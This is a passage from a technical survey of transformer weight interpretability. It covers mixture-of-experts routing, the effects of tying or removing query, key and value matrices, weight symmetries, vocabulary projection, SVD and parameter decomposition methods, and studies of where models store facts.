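The gate can be stored in a matrix whose name doesn't mention it. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen3.5-9B stores the gate in q_proj, whose 8,192 rows give each head 256 query rows followed by 256 gate rows. Setting all 512 of a head's rows to zero to remove its queries also fixes its gate at 0.5, so the experiment changes both the head's attention pattern and the size of its output. Fine-tuning q_proj can also change the gate.

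### Mixture of experts

The small MLPs in a mixture-of-experts layer, called experts, each have their own gate, up and down matrices, and a router chooses which of them process each token. In DeepSeek-V3, the router has one vector e_i per expert and computes

s_i = sigmoid(e_i · x̂′)

It picks the experts with the highest s_i + b_i, where b_i is a bias, and divides their s_i by the sum over the chosen experts to get weights w_i. The layer's output is

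Σ_i w_i W_down(i)( SiLU(W_gate(i) x̂′) ⊙ W_up(i) x̂′ )

plus the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

The router and the gate matrix are easy to confuse, particularly because the DeepSeek report calls w_i a "gating value". The router makes one decision about a whole expert, while each row of W_gate(i) controls a single neuron inside it. If the router doesn't choose an expert, that expert's neurons contribute nothing, however well their gate and up rows match the input.

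The choice of experts can depend on a bias added to each expert's score, as well as on the token's vector. Suppose three experts have s_i of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and the router picks two. With no biases, it picks the first two, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If the third has a bias of 0.2, its total of 0.7 exceeds the second's 0.6, so the router picks the third instead of the second. The third's weight, computed without the bias, is 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.38. During training, DeepSeek lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. A token's expert may therefore partly reflect this balancing, so it is risky to label an expert by the tokens it receives.

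The number of neurons also grows. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts with 3,072 neurons each, or about 2.75 million neurons in one layer, and its router picks 16 experts per token. Including the shared experts, about 2% of the layer's neurons process any one token.

Kimi K3's routed experts don't read the residual stream directly. One matrix first halves the vector from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers, the experts work at that width, and another shared matrix converts their combined output back. To find a neuron's read and write directions in the stream, you have to multiply its rows and column by these shared matrices. (*GC-MoE K3* writes W_up for the matrix that converts back, although each expert also has an up matrix in the usual sense.)

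Changing a neuron in a routed expert affects only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. A correction could therefore work for one phrasing of a question and fail for another that activates different experts. Changing e_i affects when all of expert i's neurons are used. It can also change the weights of the other chosen experts, because the weights must add up to one.

### Tying queries, keys and values together

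These designs keep separate query, key and value roles for each head. A more direct test is to make two of the matrices identical and train the model from scratch. Kayyam and colleagues did this with models of about 300 million parameters, using 10 billion training tokens.

| Constraint | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices | 5.11 | – |
| W_K = W_V | 5.27 | +3.1% |
| W_Q = W_K | 5.36 | +4.9% |
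| W_Q = W_K = W_V | 6.41 | +25.4% |

When W_K = W_V, each position uses the same vector for matching and for the content the head moves, and W_O can still convert that vector into whatever the head needs to write. Both roles can therefore be necessary without a separate matrix for each. At 1.2 billion parameters, this constraint worsened results by 2.5%.

With W_Q = W_K, two tokens always give each other the same score, apart from any effect of position encoding. A token's score for itself is then the squared length of its key, which only a token with a longer key can exceed, so heads are biased towards attending to the current token. The model still performs only modestly worse, perhaps because tokens can attend only to earlier positions, which keeps attention one-directional. Tying all three matrices harms performance much more than the separate effects of the two ties would suggest.

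Kayyam and colleagues also report that setting W_K = W_V lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by only 0.41 points at the larger size. This is weak evidence, because the untied model scored 36.4% and guessing would give about 35%. They also cite a cosine similarity of 0.73 between W_K and W_V in ordinary trained models, which suggests some redundancy. But you can change W_V and W_O together without affecting the output, so heads that compute the same thing can have different cosine similarities.

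### Removing the query matrix

Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need*, replace W_Q with the identity matrix. A single head as wide as the stream can still compute the same attention scores, because W_Qᵀ W_K can serve as its new key matrix. In a model with 12 heads and a 768-dimensional stream, each head's query becomes a fixed slice of 64 of the stream's coordinates, so the rest of the model has to put the information that head needs into those coordinates.

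In principle, the query matrix W_Q can be removed. If you rewrite the stream as x′ = W_Q x, the stream itself supplies the queries, and you can adjust every matrix that reads or writes the stream to match. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that this works for any one layer with an invertible W_Q in a model without normalisation. It doesn't generally work for all layers at once, because each layer would need its own version of the stream. Their proofs for whole models require either removing the skip connection around the MLP (which adds the MLP's input to its output) or using the same weights in every layer.

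They then trained standard GPT-style models, with normalisation and all skip connections, on about 29.5 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 124M | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller MLP | 117M | 2.955 |
| No W_Q | 117M | 2.944 |
| No W_Q, larger MLP | 124M | 2.929 |

The model without W_Q matched the larger standard one, which is good evidence that small models can do without a trained query matrix. The evidence that it is better at equal size is weaker. After a search, Karbevski and Mijoski used peak learning rates 2.7 to 3.7 times higher for the models without W_Q, while the standard models kept the usual rate. They also halved the attention scores to stop softmax from saturating early. The differences in loss are small, and the researchers did not repeat the runs with other random seeds or test the models on downstream tasks.

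Such a model still has queries, but the output and down matrices of earlier layers have to prepare them. It has no matrix you could edit to change only one head's queries. Each coordinate of the stream also always feeds the query of a particular head, so you can no longer rotate the stream freely.

### Removing the value and output matrices

In *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, He and Hofmann (2023) replaced W_V and W_O with the identity in nearly every layer of an 18-layer model trained on code. Each head then copies its own slice of coordinates unchanged from the positions it attends to. This reduced the model from 167 to 146 million parameters, and it learned about as fast per training step as a standard transformer.

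However, He and Hofmann had also removed the skip connection around attention and modified the attention weights so that each token initially attends to itself. In this design, fixing W_V and W_O gave a lower loss than training them (1.178 against 1.194). When they restored the skip connection, training the matrices worked better. This may be because a head without W_V and W_O adds what it copies to the same coordinates that already hold the current token's information, and the two mix. W_O normally lets a head write elsewhere, as the previous-token head in an induction circuit must. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama-style models could do without the two matrices, and He and Hofmann tested only models with 100 to 300 million parameters.

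## Can the weights be read without running the model?

Researchers can partly read the weights without running the model, by multiplying weight matrices together, projecting them onto the vocabulary or splitting them into simpler pieces. But the most detailed account of a language model's weights so far, a 2026 decomposition of a small model, also required the model's activations on billions of tokens. Every method has to account for the fact that different weights can compute exactly the same function.

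### Different weights, same model

As described earlier, you can undo an invertible change M to a head's W_Q by changing its W_K. If M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Mᵀ, then

(M W_Q)ᵀ (M⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

The same kind of change cancels between W_V and W_O.

Rotary embedding limits how the query and key weights can change without affecting the model's output. Each pair of query and key entries can only be rotated by one angle and rescaled by one factor. In Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves 128 free numbers per key head instead of 16,384. All the query heads that share a key head also have to change together.

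You can also change some of the MLP's weights without changing its output. Suppose a neuron's SiLU output is 2 and its up input is 3, so its activation is 6. If you multiply its up row by 10 and divide its down column by 10, the activation becomes 60, but the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream. An activation of 60 therefore doesn't necessarily have a larger effect than an activation of 6. You can't rescale the gate row this way, because SiLU(10z) is not 10 times SiLU(z).

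You can also reorder the neurons without changing the model's output, as long as you move the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down together. The numbering of neurons is therefore arbitrary, and neuron 900 in one model has no special relationship to neuron 900 in another. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) uses this symmetry to design training updates that treat each of these rows and columns as a unit.

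Ignoring such freedoms can lead to bad decisions. For example, some pruning methods rank attention heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. Doubling a head's W_Q and halving its W_K halves the gradient for W_Q and doubles the gradient for W_K, without changing what the head does. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that if both gradients are nonzero for every head, rescaling can produce any ranking.

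In one test, Kim rescaled a sentiment classifier's weights without changing its predictions, then used gradient ranking to prune 22 heads from both the original and the rescaled model. The two sets of pruned heads differed in four heads. One pruned model classified 94.84% of the examples correctly and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing. Eight public models that Kim checked were already close to balanced, so a model that hasn't been rescaled may be less vulnerable. However, some compression tools rescale weights in this way before pruning.

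The table sorts common measurements by whether they depend on an arbitrary choice. It assumes you have already merged the normalisation multipliers γ into the matrices that follow them.

| Component | Depends on an arbitrary choice | Safe to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Size of W_Q or W_K alone, single query or key entries | W_Qᵀ R W_K at each distance |
| Values and outputs | Rows of W_V, columns of W_O | W_O W_V |
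| Gated neuron | Its number, the length and sign of its up row, the size of its activation | Its gate row, the angle between its up row and down column, its activation times its down column |

The coupling scores and neuron classes described earlier rely on safe quantities.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

Even the safe quantities describe directions in the residual stream, whose coordinates have no meaning by themselves, so researchers translate the directions into tokens, which do. Geva and colleagues did this for the columns of W_down, and Elhage and colleagues did it for the attention matrices of very small models. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2, including those that read from the stream.

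Let z = W_U x be the token scores you get by applying the unembedding matrix directly to a residual vector x. If P is a matrix that undoes this step, so that P z = x, then for a row r of the MLP's input matrix,

r · x = r · (P z) = (Pᵀ r) · z

The entries of Pᵀ r show how much each token's score contributes to the neuron's input. The same substitution turns an attention score into

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = z_iᵀ (Pᵀ W_QK P) z_j

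where the matrix in the middle has one entry for every pair of tokens. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace P with W_Uᵀ and look at the tokens or pairs with the highest scores. An exact inverse works worse for this purpose, because people can read only a small part of a list of 50,000 tokens and its top entries don't represent the whole vector well.

One example in the paper projects a change in weights onto the vocabulary. The change is the difference between GPT-2's weights before and after fine-tuning to classify film reviews. The top tokens were words that express opinions about films.

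They also used the vocabulary to compare models. They projected the weights of two copies of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, onto the vocabulary. The copies had been trained from different random weights, but each layer of one matched the corresponding layer of the other well. Moving a fine-tuned classifier's weights into a model without that fine-tuning was less reliable. The resulting model reached 70% accuracy on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, in only 30% of attempts.

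Vocabulary projection has several known problems:

- It ignores normalisation and biases, and it assumes that the last step before the token scores is a single matrix. BERT and T5 have a nonlinear layer there.
- It assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. Geva and colleagues' results for lower layers, where a column's top token almost never matched the next word, suggest that this often fails.
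- GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Llama 3.1 8B has two different ones, so a row can have two different lists of top tokens.
- Dar and colleagues also project single rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V and single columns of W_O. GPT-2 has no rotary embedding, so an invertible M could mix all of a head's rows and produce different lists for the same head. They found that paired rows and columns tended to have related tokens, which suggests that training may favour some choices of M, but nothing in the architecture guarantees this.

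### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one parts without any reference to tokens:

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each part of a matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) reads along a direction v_k and writes along a direction u_k with strength σ_k. The read directions are mutually perpendicular, as are the write directions, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. For an attention head, you can apply SVD to W_O W_V, then project u_1 and v_1 onto the vocabulary to see what the strongest part writes and reads. Researchers reported in 2022 that many such directions in medium-sized language models were easy to interpret.

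*Beyond Components* (2025) uses SVD to split attention heads and MLPs into singular directions and reports that a single head can contain several independent computations. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies SVD to MLP matrices, which takes less compute than training a separate interpretive network.

The main weakness is the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. Take a matrix with two mechanisms. One reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), while the other reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1). Their sum is

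W = [1 0; 0.6 0.8]

SVD gives (0.89, 0.45) as the first read direction, which is halfway between the two real read directions, and (0.45, −0.89) as the second. Neither matches a mechanism's read direction, even though SVD reconstructs the matrix perfectly. SVD also can't return more parts than the rank of the matrix, so it can't separate mechanisms in superposition.

If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in their shared plane are equally valid singular vectors, and if the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors a lot. In a gated MLP, the singular vectors of W_up and W_down also depend on how each neuron's scale is split between its row of W_up and its column of W_down, and that split is arbitrary.

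The size of a singular value is also an imperfect guide to its importance. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the singular values of trained matrices with those expected from random ones. Both the largest and the smallest values departed from the random pattern, and their singular vectors overlapped with directions in which the model's activations vary. Looking only at the few parts with the largest singular values can therefore miss things the model has learned.

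### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also splits matrices into rank-one parts, but the parts don't have to be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the rank:

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Here Δ is whatever the parts leave out. A matrix has infinitely many decompositions like this, so the method looks for one in which the model needs only a few parts at a time. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), applied the idea mainly to toy models. In April 2026, researchers led by the company Goodfire published a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It was the first to decompose a full language model.

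VPD trains a second network to give each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. If g is 0, removing the part at that token, fully or partially, should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the part has to stay. During training, VPD multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full.

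The output must stay the same for every combination of r values, which is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output, so VPD must count both as important. The stricter test also rules out using a separate part for each training text to reproduce the right output for that text alone, because these parts would interfere with one another whenever more than one was present.

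Testing every combination is impossible, so VPD samples some at random and searches for others that do the most damage. Its training objective has five terms:

- **Stochastic reconstruction** penalises changes in the output when the r values are random.
- **Adversarial reconstruction** penalises changes when an optimiser has chosen the r values to make the output as wrong as possible.
- **Importance minimality** penalises the total causal importance, so that each token needs few parts.
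- **Frequency minimality** adds a penalty that grows faster than a part's frequency of use. One part that matters on half of all tokens costs more than two parts that each matter on a quarter, which encourages VPD to split up parts that do two unrelated jobs.
- **The leftover penalty** keeps Δ small.

VPD avoids one of the ambiguities described earlier. Replacing W_Q with M W_Q turns each part u vᵀ into (M u) vᵀ, so v, the direction the part reads from the stream, stays the same.

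But VPD requires much more than the weights. Its training settings imply that it uses about 13 billion tokens of text, and its network for predicting causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being explained.

### What the parts look like

The researchers decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Each layer has six attention heads and six weight matrices instead of seven, because its MLP is an older type with no gate matrix. The results therefore don't show how well VPD would work on a gated MLP.

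VPD started with 38,912 parts and ended with 9,972 still in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token. In attention layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero), the query, key, value and output matrices had 15, 48, 226 and 97 parts in use. Each of these matrices can have a rank of up to 768, so the decomposition describes them with many fewer directions than the maximum.

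Most query and key parts had substantial weights in several heads, and none was confined to one. This is weak evidence that heads share a computation, but an ablation provides stronger evidence. One query part and one key part, each important on more than 96% of tokens, had a strong positive interaction at short distances. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them. Removing any other query part had no visible effect on this pattern. Studying one head at a time would therefore reveal only part of this mechanism.

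Another query part responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems", but it usually has causal importance only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. This makes sense, because a query can affect attention only if some key matches it. One matching key part responds to "it", and another responds mainly to "there". The match with "it" is somewhat imprecise and sometimes makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

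### How it compares with transcoders

Transcoders are the usual alternative for tracing computations through MLPs. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate an MLP with only a few units active at a time. When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, VPD raised the model's loss less than ordinary transcoders did for the same number of active units. This was true for all three ways they counted active units.

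That comparison favoured VPD, which is trained on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to match each layer's activations. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 under the conditions they were trained for, compared with 0.32–0.42 for VPD.

However, when transcoders trained on the original model's activations received activations containing earlier transcoders' errors, the loss rose by roughly 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's results were similar across all the test conditions. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, whereas VPD can only use pieces of the model's own weights.

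VPD also showed little feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general unit with several narrow ones. The number of live parts stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available increased eightfold, whereas the number of live transcoder units grew almost in proportion to the number available.

The method did less well on consistency between runs. The researchers matched each part in one run to the most similar part in a run with a different random seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.61–0.81. The researchers suggest that many decompositions may be equally good, in which case no single list of parts is correct.

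### How robust is the decomposition?

The central claim of VPD is that you can remove unimportant parts in any combination. To test this, the researchers used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
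| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search finds combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal makes the model much worse than that one.

The researchers argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement. If many inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, the noise mostly cancels, but an adversary can keep all the positive contributions and remove all the negative ones. This is a reasonable objection to the most extreme results. However, the researchers say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they rely on robustness to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model.

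The problem also affects individual explanations. Given "<u, v", the model predicts a closing ">". When the researchers removed all but fourteen parts, the model still made this prediction, but the explanation failed completely under adversarial ablation. They needed 162 parts for a similar prediction, after "<u", when they used adversarial ablation to choose them.

Even with only the important parts active, the decomposed model is noticeably worse than the original. Its loss was 2.94 instead of 2.71, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Editing one part by hand did change a behaviour of the model, which is some evidence that the parts are useful despite these problems.

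### Tying parts to activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which is easier to apply to larger models. It ties each rank-one part to one feature in the model's activations and switches the part on only when that feature is present. ASPD trains the active parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, whereas VPD learns from changes in the model's final output, several layers later.

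The researchers compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. A judge model saw four texts that activated one part of the matrix and one text that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder variant | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input matrix | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B, down matrix | 62% | 29% | 20% |
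| Qwen 3 8B, attention output matrix | 57% | 60% | 22% |

ASPD parts were also better targets for intervention. In Qwen 3 8B, removing the ASPD parts most strongly linked to a chosen feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random parts did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, so choosing parts by their links to the feature didn't help.

These results are good evidence that learning from a matrix's own output works better in large models. They are weaker evidence that ASPD can explain a large model, because the only model it fully decomposed was GPT-2 small, into 442,368 parts across 72 matrices. In its layer-7 MLP, the researchers traced a step in which one part reads features for broadcasters such as NBC and Fox, and another writes more general news-related features.

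ASPD also lacks the main guarantee that VPD is designed to provide, because it doesn't require the parts to add up to the original matrix or the output to be preserved under arbitrary combinations of removals. The researchers tried adding these requirements and found mixed or negative effects. ASPD therefore describes what a matrix does on typical text, but it's less clear whether the parts it finds correspond to separate mechanisms in the weights.

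### Recovering one mechanism at a time

Researchers can also give up on explaining the whole model. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from complete explanations of neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) keeps VPD's adversarial test but decomposes only the weights needed for a chosen set of texts. Each matrix is split into a few rank-one parts and a catch-all component for everything else. On the chosen texts, the adversary can remove the catch-all, so the rank-one parts must be sufficient without it. On other texts, the catch-all is always present, which trains the parts not to interfere there. When the researchers left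 out the other texts, the parts still explained the chosen texts, but removing those parts damaged the model on other texts.

They applied this to the same four-layer model and chose text written in CSS, a language for styling web pages. The method used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but not on other languages (2 or more). One part responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

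The method also worked on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The target was just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 parts. When the researchers swapped the write directions in two pairs of parts, the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. The swap result is stronger evidence than reconstruction alone, because the parts weren't trained to work after a swap.

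Two short, memorised phrases are an easy case, though, and the method might not work as well for knowledge that a model can express in many ways. The parts also capture only as much of a mechanism as the chosen texts activate. If a model has a backup mechanism for the same task, the catch-all could absorb it, and a researcher might then wrongly believe that they had found all the weights responsible for a behaviour. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a preliminary test for this but consider the question far from settled.

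## Do MLP matrices store facts while attention matrices move them?

A common account of factual recall, in which MLP matrices hold the facts and attention matrices move them to where they are used, is partly right. The architecture guarantees that only attention can move information between positions. Whether MLPs hold most of the facts, and whether attention matrices hold some too, has to be tested on trained models. Experiments support a large role for early and middle MLPs in looking up facts about a subject, but not a clean division, because some attention heads also seem to hold associations.

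*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known version of the account. It proposes that when a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of", middle-layer MLPs respond to the subject at its last token and write out properties the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. The proposal makes separate claims about the type of matrix, the range of layers and the token position, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

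### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing measures which activations a model needs to recall a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the probabilities for the Space Needle sentence in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

1. The model reads the sentence normally while the researcher saves every activation. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
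2. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and runs the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but replaces one activation, such as an MLP's output at the last subject token, with its saved value. Any rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the effect of that activation.

If the third run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.462, the activation would have recovered half of what the noise removed.

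Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy one. Restoring the whole residual vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points of that drop. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time.

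| Restored outputs | Position | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, ten layers | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
| Attention, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention, ten layers | Last token of the prompt | about 8 points |

A further experiment tested whether the residual vector matters because of what later MLPs do with it. It restored the vector but kept the MLP outputs at that position fixed to their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers mostly kept theirs. Fixing the attention outputs to their noisy values did not make a similar difference. This is good evidence that middle MLPs do something essential to the subject's representation.

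Some results differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last token of the name. In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, attention also mattered in the first layers at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues thought that attention might store some facts there, or that models with fewer layers might have to combine the words of a name more quickly.

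Causal tracing also measures activations, not weights. If restoring an MLP's output brings back "Seattle", that output carried information needed for the answer. The MLP's weights may have supplied that information, or the MLP may have passed on information from an earlier component.

### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, removed parts of the computation instead of restoring them. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They describe recall as three steps.

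**MLPs add information about the subject.** The team projected the residual vector at the last subject token onto the vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at this position in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

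**The relation reaches the last position.** The researchers blocked the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", in a few neighbouring layers at a time to find where this mattered most. The probability of the answer fell by 35–45%.

**Attention extracts the answer.** Blocking attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, and the layers where blocking mattered most came later than those for the relation. In 68.2% of prompts, the model's final answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs.

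The answers that attention extracted in the third step ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention must have selected them from many candidates rather than just copying the subject's most prominent property. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's vectors, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

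The 88% drop shows that early MLPs supply most of the content related to a subject, but related words don't always correspond to facts about it. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

### Attention heads that hold associations

The same study found evidence against a strict division. Geva and colleagues expressed each head's OV matrix as a map from input tokens to output tokens, as in the test for copying heads, and looked up the subject's tokens. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among some head's top ten outputs for one of those tokens. These subject-to-answer mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and the heads that appeared most often had hundreds of them each.

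This calculation uses only the embeddings and the head's own weights, so an association it finds doesn't depend on an MLP. It is an approximation, because a head in a running model reads vectors that earlier layers have modified instead of bare embeddings. With many heads to search, some matches could also be coincidences. The result shows that value and output matrices can hold facts, but not how much the model relies on facts stored there.

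Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at the last position, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. For prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", they measured how much each head and MLP directly raised the logits of different tokens. They found four kinds of contribution:

- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of its properties, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One such head still promotes "basketball" when a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
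- **Relation heads** attend to "country" and promote many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and do both jobs.
- **MLPs** at the last position promote many countries without favoring the correct one.

Each contribution can be too weak or too vague to give the answer alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" gains 4 and the others gain 2, so if all four logits started equal, "Italy" becomes about 7.4 times as likely as each of the others. No single component needs to store both that the Colosseum is in Italy and that the question is about countries.

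This complicates the search for a fact's location, since the model may still answer correctly through the other routes when an experiment removes one. But it is compatible with facts being stored in early MLPs, because the subject heads read vectors that those MLPs have already enriched, and Chughtai and colleagues studied only the direct effects of MLPs at the last position. Their dataset was also small and handwritten.

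### Are facts special?

Dai and colleagues had earlier proposed that a fact can be traced to a handful of "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call this view "at best, an oversimplification". They applied the same search to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for singular determiners ("this", "that") and another for plural ones ("these", "those"). Grammar was about as localised as facts were, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

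Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words that were not in the search, such as "several". It also affected "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues therefore think the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of the grammar tests. Editing facts through knowledge neurons also worked poorly, with success rates of 1.66–47.86% in earlier tests on two models and two datasets.

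They also repeated causal tracing. They couldn't distinguish an early MLP stage from a late attention stage for grammar or for many individual facts. The claim that MLP matrices store facts while attention matrices move them therefore describes an average over many facts better than it describes each one.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. One of their arguments is that after an edit making Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This is a fair objection to describing the stored pattern as knowledge in the ordinary sense, but it is weaker evidence about where the pattern is stored, because these models may recall facts in only one direction. Chughtai and colleagues point out that training on "A is B" strengthens the route from A to B but does not necessarily create one from B to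 A.

### Do gated models work the same way?

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J have the older MLP without a gate. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models, including gated ones from the Llama and Qwen families and versions of both that DeepSeek had trained further. They used 100 facts that each model could recall.

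Restoring activations gave similar results for Llama and GPT models, with the largest effects in early MLPs. In Qwen models, early attention at the last subject token also had a large effect. The researchers then restored a clean state but held either the attention or the MLP output at its noisy value in the layer where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed.

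| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLPs matter far more in every model. But when Choe and colleagues zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token, removing early attention caused a large drop in Qwen models. They consider this test more reliable because information can get around a single blocked attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

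Another explanation is that early attention assembles the name. The last token of "Space Needle" can't get information from "Space" without attention, so an MLP lookup would fail even if the MLPs held every fact. The test also counted words related to the subject among the model's top 50 predictions rather than checking the answer. The difference didn't follow model families exactly, since Llama 3.2 3B behaved like Qwen in this test while Llama 3.1 8B behaved like GPT. Choe and colleagues don't know what causes the differences.

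The conditional enrichment neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in gated models may carry out the enrichment step of recall, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Training with one component frozen

A different approach is to stop a component from learning and see what the model can no longer do. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (earlier titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*), using small Llama-style models with gated MLPs. They left some matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else.

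One task was to memorise 262,144 random pairs, each linking a key to one of 512 numbers, which requires storing the pairs in the weights. Another was to read up to 30 pairs in the prompt and return the value for one of the keys, which only requires finding that value in the text.

| Model | Memorising | Bits stored per trained parameter | Retrieving from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
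| MLP matrices frozen | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| W_Q and W_K frozen | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| Fixed random attention pattern | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

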